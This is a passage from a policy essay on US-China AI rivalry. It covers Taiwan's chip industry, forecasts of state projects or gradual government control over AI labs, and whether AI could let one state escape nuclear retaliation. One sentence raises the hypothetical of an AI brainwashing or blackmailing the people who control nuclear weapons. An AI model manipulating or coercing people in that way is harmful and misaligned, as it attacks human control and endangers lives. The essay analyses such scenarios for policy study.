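By Hsiao's own argument, AI would play an important part in any war over Taiwan. If the AI race makes the island more valuable to Washington, it could affect whether American forces intervene, and US intelligence expects Beijing to consider the likelihood of intervention before using force. AI could also affect how large the war would be. China would have good reason to leave American bases alone if it thought the United States might stay out, but it would be more tempted to attack them in the first hours if it felt sure that the Americans would intervene to protect their supply of chips. The Department of Defense estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, far enough to hit American forces in Japan and Guam.

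Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to build a business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. The case should be easier to make at home. If Beijing wants Taiwan regardless of economics, as she argues, a business case may persuade it to delay but is unlikely to change its aim. The case will also become less persuasive as China learns to do without Taiwanese chips.

AI might also influence Taiwanese politics. Taiwan's planned limits on chip sales were part of its trade talks with Washington, and Chinese state media accuse the ruling party of letting the United States hollow out the island's industry. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip business, dismisses the accusation and says Taiwan's chip industry is enjoying its best years ever. But if enough voters believed the accusation in 2028, the AI race would have affected the election Beijing is waiting for.

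This view is weakest on the timing of an attack, because China's patience depends partly on the belief that time is on its side. Morris thinks that belief rests largely on where Taiwan's politics are heading, but advances in American AI could weaken it too. The specialists who discussed the Asia Society's report disagreed about which country AI is helping more. Some expected America's advantage in chips and computing power to grow. Others thought China was already ahead in using AI in industry and spreading it through the economy, and Chinese leaders who agreed would see AI as another reason to wait.

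## Opposing predictions about government control of AI companies

A government that thinks AI will decide which country is stronger has reason to fear a rival's AI companies and to control its own. Some forecasters expect that control to take the form of one large state project, while others expect officials to gain power over private companies gradually. Critics think either form would be a mistake because it would give the state too much control.

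### The case for expecting a state project

The best-known prediction of a state project is Aschenbrenner's, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to become sombre in 2026 or 2027 as officials grasped what AI could do, and some form of government AGI project to follow by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and the main companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts.

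He thought this could happen without literal nationalization. The government might form a joint venture with the AI companies and the cloud providers that own the data centres, and treat them much as the Pentagon treats Boeing, which builds bombers but belongs to private shareholders. The companies could sell civilian products after the most dangerous period.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with espionage. China could copy a finished model from a few hard drives, and he doubts that any private company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Good enough security would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and help that only the government can give. He also expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Whoever commanded it would be more powerful than the armed forces, and he thinks no chief executive or non-profit board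 should have that power.

The rest of Aschenbrenner's case depends on AI developing quickly. During an intelligence explosion, someone might have to choose between delaying a training run because the safety test results were ambiguous and continuing because China had just stolen the previous model. Competing companies might all continue, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to make its systems safer. He accepts that ordinary regulation might be enough if AI developed more slowly.

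The espionage argument supports less than he claims. Officials could vet staff and guard buildings, as they do at defence contractors, and still leave several companies to compete. These measures would do less to answer his argument about command, because he objects to any private person having the final say.

A government project could take control of advanced AI development without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to direct most of the available computing power to the project, so that nobody else could train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that pooling computing power would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. That is roughly twice the current American lead over China, so pooling would appeal to officials who worry about the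 race.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the idea some official standing when it made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority for orders. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

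Despite the name, the Commission's proposal resembled a huge purchasing programme more than the original Manhattan Project, which an army general ran and for which the government owned the main plants. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. A year later, the Commission's list of priorities began instead with a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

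Alex Karp expects nationalization for a different reason. He runs Palantir, which sells AI to governments and armed forces. At a technology summit earlier in 2026, he warned that companies would be nationalized if they destroyed white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military (Gizmodo, *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People*). In June he said he had been telling other technology executives the same thing for six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

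That month Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to make the largest AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, and Trump said the government might take stakes in them. Karp predicted that within two years people would wonder why Sanders had asked for only 50% (The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*).

Karp's warning is useful because it doesn't depend on AGI. Voters who have lost their jobs could demand public ownership even if AI never becomes superintelligent. But he wants companies to change their behaviour, and if they do, nationalization may never happen. He also has a commercial interest in persuading other technology companies that refusing military work is dangerous, since Palantir's business depends on it.

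Even if Karp is right about ownership, Aschenbrenner could be wrong about a government project. A public fund could own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, collect dividends from both and appoint some of their directors while the two companies kept competing.

### How Aschenbrenner's forecast has fared

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, including the forecast that a shortage of electricity would hold back American data centres more than a shortage of chips would. The political forecasts had mostly failed. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project.

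Concern about AI has grown since then. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government power to block training runs and releases, while OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. In an exit poll after the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

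But Aschenbrenner expected officials to agree on what to do, and they haven't. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) describes Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role. The proposals attracting support would mostly restrain AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. A ban would be a drastic use of state power, but it would be almost the opposite of a project to build superintelligence first.

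Aschenbrenner also thought that discovering Chinese spying at the AI companies would probably help trigger the project. The closest event so far is the Nvidia scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Congress responded by calling for investigations and tighter chip controls. Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, so the theft of a leading model might still provoke a much bigger response.

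Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that he expected the government to act late and then suddenly. After Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the government formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The committee then ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort to build one began only in December 1941. A forecast of late, sudden action will look wrong until shortly before it comes true, and his runs until the end of 2028. So far, a forecast of only new rules and contracts would have been more accurate.

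### Control by degrees

Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, gives the best account of the gradual view in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026. He thinks the word "nationalization" distracts from more practical questions, such as who holds a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. He expects American control to grow in stages:

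1. Visibility comes first. Companies tell the government about their data centres and any serious incidents, and let officials test their models.
2. The next stage is conditional permission, in which officials can watch training runs, delay a release, restrict who uses a model or stop a company from giving away its weights.
3. Operational integration means that companies develop some models in secret for the government and come to depend on its contracts. They get priority for chips and power, and officials direct some of their capacity.
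4. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes.

Officials have already used some of these powers. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June.

Triolo expects the companies to become much like defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in an emergency. This would avoid the long disputes over compensation and constitutional rights that a takeover would bring, and would leave the companies' many commercial contracts in place.

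He names four triggers that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond. The first is a model that crosses a recognised capability threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making it much easier to engineer a dangerous organism. This would matter more if the company itself admitted that the model was too dangerous to release. The second is loss of visibility, where officials learn of a major training run too late or can't judge the result themselves. The third is military dependence, because armed forces that rely on a model for cyber operations or targeting will want guaranteed access and the power to overrule its maker. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has combined frontier AI with its weapons in a way that threatens the American lead.

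The first trigger may be close. According to Ya Libnan, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest models, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its releases. Officials could also lose visibility, because Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review before release, which may tell them little about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

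Part of the geopolitical trigger Triolo describes, a major loophole in offshore computing, has arguably occurred too. Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad, and Washington responded with the November licence rule, which fits his expectation that officials try lesser measures first.

The stages are less orderly in practice than they look in a list. Anthropic's models were already in use in classified government systems while much of the reporting in the first stage was still voluntary. Lau and colleagues report that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, which fits none of the four stages. Triolo himself expects officials to respond to each crisis more by improvising than by legislating. His prediction is also harder to disprove than Aschenbrenner's, since almost any new rule would seem to confirm it.

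Triolo expects the Chinese state to steer AI companies more than seize them. Beijing can already influence them through licences, party officials, state customers and access to computing power, and a blunt takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. He thinks it would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted instructions, if an AI caused a serious safety or political incident, or if leading companies used foreign data centres that Beijing couldn't control. A military crisis over Taiwan or an American breakthrough could have the same effect. Even then, he expects tighter licences and direct orders before any change of ownership.

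Triolo and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance. If dangerous capabilities arrive one by one over several years, officials can respond to each with a new rule or contract. If AI research speeds up so much that the situation changes every week, officials may skip most of the stages. Triolo allows for this possibility by making an exception for a sudden leap in capability.

### The danger of concentrating control in the state

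Opponents of state control worry most about what a government would do with the power. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in October 2026, makes the best recent case. Cato points out that AI companies have taken on more and more duties this year while the government's powers remain vague. The executive branch can impose heavy sanctions on a company without a specific law, a defined threshold or published reasons.

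Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". An agreement signed under that threat is not really voluntary. The same powers would let a president punish a company whose chatbot seemed too "woke", or one accused of spreading misinformation. This objection applies to Triolo's middle stages as much as to a state project, and perhaps more, because informal pressure leaves less for a court to review.

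Concentrated control could also remove independent checks. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but nobody inside a state project could refuse such uses. A government that built AI itself would also be judging the safety of its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly for that reason.

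Safety research might slow down as well. Researchers at competing companies can publish each other's failures, try different methods and resign in protest. In a secret project, a mistaken view of what is safe could go unchallenged for longer. But Aschenbrenner is right that competition gives companies a reason to take less care over safety.

Several companies are safer than one project only if they listen to each other's warnings. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a warning from any one of them would stop the others, disaster happens only if all three miss the flaw, a 0.1% chance. If one careless company is enough to cause a disaster, the chance is about 27%. A single project of equal skill would have a 10% chance in both cases. The executives' appeals for binding rules suggest they don't trust one another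 to heed warnings.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer adds that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls but not to reject all of them, since few people would want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

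Supporters of state control reply that private control has the same faults. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that the American military could already seize power, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. He writes that AI companies' own safeguards, by contrast, failed their first test. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within days.

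The reply is a strong argument against leaving the companies alone but a weaker one for a state project. Courts and legislatures can restrain a government only if they have legal limits to enforce, and Cato complains that they currently have very few. A state project would also combine a company's control of the technology with a government's power to arrest and tax people. Aschenbrenner accepts part of this criticism. Congress as a whole and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he would want the Senate to confirm the officials in charge of an AI version.

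Some proposals would give the state less power. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk, and non-voting shares that would pay citizens part of the profits. A golden share would leave the research in private hands, but a president could misuse the veto unless the law defined what counted as a risk to public safety.

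### What would tell the two predictions apart

Aschenbrenner and Triolo both expect the companies to stay largely private, so ownership would be a poor test of their opposing predictions. Better signs would be whether rival companies start working as one and who decides what they build.

| What to watch | State project | Control by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies | They pool their best researchers and computing power | They remain rivals under similar rules |
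| Training runs | Officials choose what to build next | Companies choose, and officials approve, delay or restrict |
| Public money | Congress pays for the largest training runs | Government agencies pay to use the models |
| Defense Production Act | Sends chips to a single project | Requires reports, or priority for particular orders |
| Reaction to a major shock | A merged effort within months | New licences, audits and contracts |

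Several events that would make headlines would be weak evidence for either prediction. One is the government taking a stake in an AI company, because Trump's administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, by a Cato estimate that Lichtenberg cites, and has not merged them into a state project. More classified work would also fit both predictions, unless the researchers doing it left their separate companies to work together.

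The new Congress could provide better evidence in 2027. Amodei suggested giving the government the power to block training and releases. He also suggested independent audits, government-mandated evaluators inside AI companies and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. A law with similar measures would make much of Triolo's first two stages compulsory. It would also be slight evidence against Aschenbrenner's prediction, because officials with working controls would have less need for a government project.

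Triolo expects officials to rely on licences and contracts first, and to consider seizure only if those fall short or there is a crisis. If the US government instead went from voluntary testing to a merged national effort within a few months, Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Manhattan Project would seem much more apt.

If the companies are still separate at the end of 2028, Aschenbrenner's forecast will have failed. If they are close to superintelligence by then and Washington has not taken charge, he will have misjudged how governments behave. If superintelligence still looks distant, he will have been wrong about the technology, and his claim about Washington's reaction will remain untested.

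## Whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage, and whether leaders expect it

The fear of a preventive attack and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project are both based on the idea that AI might let one country dominate all the others. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. China, Russia and the United States can each destroy an enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield, so a country with superintelligence would have to take that ability away before it could safely dictate terms to any of them. Whether it could do so depends mostly on physics and engineering. Leaders' expectations matter separately, because a government could start a war out of fear of a capability that its rival would never have had.

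### What it would take to escape retaliation

The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them against an enemy's population without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but now it is very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares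 more can outbid a stronger one. Even if AI made a country ten times richer, a weaker nuclear power that cared more could still outbid it.

To change it, an attacker would have to keep nearly all of the other country's warheads from reaching their targets. The attacker could try to destroy them before launch, block the launch orders, or shoot the missiles down.

Submarines are especially hard to destroy because they can hide in a vast amount of water, and an attacker would have to sink every one at sea at about the same time. Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, can move after a satellite has passed over. AI could help an attacker find both by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals into a single picture, which is called sensor fusion. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that this task may be too complex for any computer, and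 that decoys can make it harder still. But such results concern the hardest cases, and a real navy's submarines might be easier to find. For instance, analysts generally consider China's missile submarines noisier than American ones.

A cyberattack on a nuclear command system would probably disrupt it only temporarily. The defender could repair the system and fire unless the attacker first destroyed the weapons or toppled the government. Fearon expects nuclear powers to respond to better hacking by isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and by using printed tables of codes. Submarines and mobile launchers still need radio links, which are harder to isolate. A more alarming remedy is to let missiles launch without orders from the top. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal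 to weaker states that are losing ground.

Missile defence looks harder still. An opponent can build more missiles, add decoys or use weapons that change course in flight. It can also avoid the defences by sending uncrewed submarines towards ports, or by smuggling small bombs into the country beforehand. Fearon points out that governments fail to keep drugs out despite trying hard. But a state that hid nuclear bombs in a rival's cities would run a serious risk of theft, accident or discovery, so hiding them is more a last resort than a dependable deterrent.

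### How many warheads would get through

Suppose that 200 warheads survive a surprise attack and their owner launches them all at the attacker's cities. A defence that stopped 99% of them, far better than any existing system could manage against such a large attack, would still let two through on average, and each could kill hundreds of thousands of people. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance that nothing gets through is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of no hits, the defence would have to stop about 99.95% of the warheads.

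An attacker would do better by combining all three methods, because each one reduces the number of warheads left for the next. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024. The table assumes that China has 600 and would fire every one it could. The percentages are illustrative, and each applies to the warheads left after the previous step.

| Destroyed before launch | Kept from launching | Shot down | Average number of hits | Chance of at least one hit |
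|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 15 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 6 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% | 0.006 | 0.6% |

So escaping retaliation is mathematically possible, but only if every part of the attacker's plan works very well. If the first strike and the missile defence are each 90% effective but the cyberattack fails completely, six warheads land, compared with probably none or one if the cyberattack also works.

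The attacker also has to know how well each part will work. A government that expected the results in the bottom row and got those in the row above would face a 45% chance of losing a city instead of 0.6%. Fearon stresses that nobody could find out in advance how well the parts would work. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a government can't rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force. The plan would have thousands of uncertain steps, and even a brilliant AI would have little data to estimate the odds.

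The table also oversimplifies by assuming that failures are unrelated. If every interceptor had the same software flaw, a 99% average interception rate might mean a 99% chance of stopping everything and a 1% chance of stopping nothing. A leader might prefer those odds, but would have no reliable way to tell whether the interceptors would fail separately or all at once.

Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state get its way while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might still hold back because it could lose several cities. He considers one exotic plan, in which tiny drones set off explosions that temporarily jam missile launchers, and thinks it could leave dozens of warheads usable.

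### Countermeasures against an intelligence explosion

Fearon's main argument is that a threatened country would respond, and wouldn't need AGI to do so. Worries about American missile defences, for example, seem to have already contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel long distances. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies couldn't follow. This would work poorly for China, since Qinghai Lake is only about 30 metres deep. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly argued that nuclear deterrence would probably survive even large advances in AI.

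People who expect an intelligence explosion think this underestimates how strange the situation would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A defence minister in 1925 could hardly have planned against satellites and guided missiles. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them.

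Fearon calls this kind of reasoning "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and the only rational course is to destroy all AI research. Racing to build it first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

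Fearon prefers to look for things that a superintelligence couldn't do. If a general chooses between two plans by flipping a coin in private, no AI can know which plan was chosen before the order goes out. Wars and crises also depend on too many hidden details for anyone to predict exactly. These limits are real, but they don't settle much about nuclear weapons, because a submarine still makes noise that could reveal its location even if its plans are secret. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he adds that in such a world nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

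The better objection to a sudden decisive advantage is that building things takes time. Factories have to produce any new systems for finding submarines or shooting down missiles, and armed forces then have to learn to use them. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of research at the old pace, which could be enough to design a revolutionary missile defence. But if the defence takes another four years to build, the rival can use that time to invent the same technology, steal it or prepare a response.

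Someone who expects AI to run the factories and build robots as well would estimate less than four years. The rival would also respond faster if it had similar AI, but not if it were far behind. Disagreement about decisive advantage is therefore largely about whether the leader can keep its advantage until it finishes building.

A cyberattack is the fastest way to turn an AI lead into a military advantage, because software needs no factory. Fearon accepts that AI could greatly strengthen a country's conventional forces, at least briefly, if it could find every enemy intrusion in that country's networks while disabling the enemy's military communications. This seems the most plausible way for a six-month lead to matter in a war. It could help an attacker win the first week, but it would leave most of the enemy's warheads intact.

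### How long a lead would last

Delaney points out that US supremacy would depend on how large the gap between American and Chinese capabilities becomes, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not be enough by itself. The gap may never become decisive if Chinese spies can still steal American models well into an intelligence explosion, or if Chinese companies can imitate those models quickly.

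Stealing a model would help China only so much, because it would still need chips to run it. With roughly 16 times as much computing power, the United States could run 16 copies of an AI researcher for every copy that China ran. Those extra copies might soon invent something better, which China would then have to steal too. A theft would narrow the gap in quality but not in the number of copies, and nobody knows which would matter more. One excellent model might be enough to find a single clever way into an enemy's network, but having 16 times as many copies would help a great deal in designing and testing thousands of new weapons.

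Even an ordinary, temporary advantage could matter in a war over Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, and those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. But in general he expects AI to help defenders more, since attackers have to cross open ground or water where sensors can find them. He also expects better hacking to make commanders doubt their own equipment. If a missile test fails, they won't know whether a faulty part or a hacker caused it. That would make any complicated operation, including an invasion, riskier to start.

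Fearon's case is persuasive for a lead of months and less so for a lead of many years. A country that stayed a decade ahead while AI improved rapidly would have time to build new sensors and defences, and its rival might run out of good responses. But the American lead is about half a year, and China has several ways to shorten it, so it looks unlikely that the United States could escape nuclear retaliation in the near future.

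### What American leaders seem to believe

In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, fears that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to fire.

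American leaders talk as if AI will decide which country is strongest. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 quoted Trump as saying that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rendall and colleagues also quote his claim that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". A US memorandum of June 2026 uses the phrase "technological overmatch", which in military language usually means having equipment so much better than the enemy's that the enemy can't fight back effectively. This aim is ambitious, but it concerns winning battles, and an army can have overmatch against a country that still has working nuclear missiles.

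Trump's actions suggest that he doesn't expect AI to produce a decisive advantage soon. He approved the sale of H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent tariff, and he would hardly have done so if he thought the next year or two would permanently settle the balance of power. The rules of November 2026 are more consistent with expecting a decisive advantage soon, but they followed a spying scandal, which is enough to explain them.

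Trump may be more optimistic about other ways of escaping retaliation. In May 2025 he said that his planned missile defence system, the Golden Dome, would have a success rate "very close to 100 percent". He was promising to protect Americans, but Chinese planners can also do the multiplication in the table, and the system looks much more dangerous to them if they also expect AI to help the United States find their submarines and launchers.

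The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese networks. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Mythos's ability to find previously undetected software flaws as a glimpse of the growing stakes. If the report about the agency is accurate, Chinese officials have a reason to take AI-assisted hacking seriously. But it is much weaker evidence that AI could stop a missile launch, because breaking into a network to read messages is far easier than disabling a nuclear force that is partly offline.

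### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Western descriptions of China's aims differ. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says that China has declared that it intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) write that Washington and Beijing have both made global leadership in AI a strategic imperative. But Rendall and colleagues do not think that China yet appears "bent on racing to superintelligence".

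These claims can be reconciled, because a government can want the world's best AI industry, and say so publicly, without believing that one more breakthrough would let it dominate all other countries. Similarly, most countries that want to lead in electric cars don't expect a decisive strategic advantage from them.

China's published plans are mainly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through industry, science, public services and daily life. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government racing to AGI would care more about what its best model can do than about how widely people use AI.

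Beijing's chip policy may reveal more about its expectations than its plans do. It limited imports of the H200 while Washington was willing to sell, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. That makes sense if Beijing expects a long competition and wants to strengthen its own chip industry, but it would be a strange choice if Beijing expected the competition to end in 2027 or 2028.

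Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the government. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it benefits commercially from such forecasts. Still, the Chinese state could take over a company's AGI project if its leaders decided to join a race, so the lack of an official race today is only partly reassuring.

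Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at one of Beijing's leading universities, writes that "no major power wants to fall behind" in AI but that the technology creates dangers no country can manage alone. It wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings and presents China as open to dialogue. An academic centre doesn't speak for Xi, and a country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to slow down and talk.

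In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes the agreement as modest but a possible basis for further talks. It shows that both leaders saw a connection between AI and nuclear weapons, but their concern was a machine launching missiles by mistake. The agreement did not address the danger that AI might help one country find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons.

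### What China would see and what it would infer

China's views could change if American progress accelerated. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. He expects China's understanding of AI to grow considerably in the next few years as its effects become obvious.

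He thinks Beijing would probably notice an intelligence explosion in time. China has capable spies, American companies probably can't keep them out, and self-improving AI would probably take months or years to pull far ahead. If it took only weeks, China might learn too late to respond. If it took many years, China could keep up and would have less to fear. The dangerous pace is in between, slow enough for Chinese officials to see the gap growing but too fast for them to close it.

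Noticing rapid AI progress is easier than predicting what it will lead to. A spy could report that an American company had automated its research and doubled its models' performance in two months, but Beijing could not learn from any stolen document whether this would lead to a perfect missile defence or just better software. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence at all. These doubters might dismiss an accurate report, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But if they were wrong, China could panic when it found itself far behind with little warning.

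American secrecy makes the problem worse. Chinese officials can test a public model themselves, but they have to rely on spies to judge one that Anthropic or OpenAI has not released. They can't tell from the secrecy alone whether the model is a product the company considers unsafe, a secret weapon or a disappointment.

Delaney also estimates a 60% chance that China, if it expected disempowerment, would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Combined with the 70% chance that China would expect disempowerment, these estimates give about 25% for the whole sequence. Lowering that 70% to 30% would reduce the result to about 11%. These are one researcher's judgments, and he notes that the probabilities affect one another, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate. They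 still show how much a forecast of sabotage depends on what a few people in Beijing come to believe.

### Trying out beliefs in games

Researchers can't observe leaders facing a rival's superintelligence, so some use games in which people play the governments. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) describes one called Breakwater, in which the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry to gain a lead or prevent the other from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to learn when competitors would resort to cyberattacks or military force, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

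Breakwater is useful for studying how beliefs affect decisions. Most written scenarios, including *AI 2027*, must specify in advance what the Chinese leadership thinks. In a game, researchers can give two groups of players the same facts but different expectations about AGI and compare what they do. RAND presents the results of the early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses", which is about as much as such a game can support. Players know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and a few sessions can't show how often a real government would attack.

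In the earlier RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. This suggests that officials could read the same intelligence report and disagree about whether it described an emergency. The participants were advising Washington, so we can't infer from the exercises what Xi would do.

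In a CSIS exercise with members of two congressional committees, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces already holding their largest military exercise around Taiwan and effectively quarantining the island. The agent may imitate past Chinese hacking well, but no past operation was a response to superintelligence, so its prediction of how Beijing would respond to it would be a guess, just as a human player's would be.

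## What losing Taiwan's chip factories would do to American and Chinese AI

If a war or blockade stopped chips from leaving Taiwan, American AI companies would keep the chips already in their data centres but lose most of their supply of new ones. China would gain only if Chinese developers lost less. That depends on how much each country relies on Taiwan, how many chips each already has, and how many each can get from elsewhere.

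### What "90%" measures

In 2022, Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, according to a 2024 update of a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Many sources give a higher figure. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* puts Taiwan's share of advanced chip production at about 90%, and the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* puts its share of "leading-edge" manufacturing at more than 90%. Vision of Humanity gives Taiwan 92% of capacity for the most advanced logic chips, a figure that probably comes from the original 2021 study, which used 2019 data for chips below 10 nanometres. These chips are only a small part of the industry, and Vision of Humanity puts Taiwan's share at 37% of all logic chip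 manufacturing and 20% of all chip production.

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. TSMC counts 7 nanometres and below as advanced, and these chips made up 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The research firm TrendForce counts 16/14 nanometres and below, and estimated that Taiwan had 68% of this capacity, according to van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. TrendForce put Taiwan's share at 80% for processes that need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced that ASML makes.

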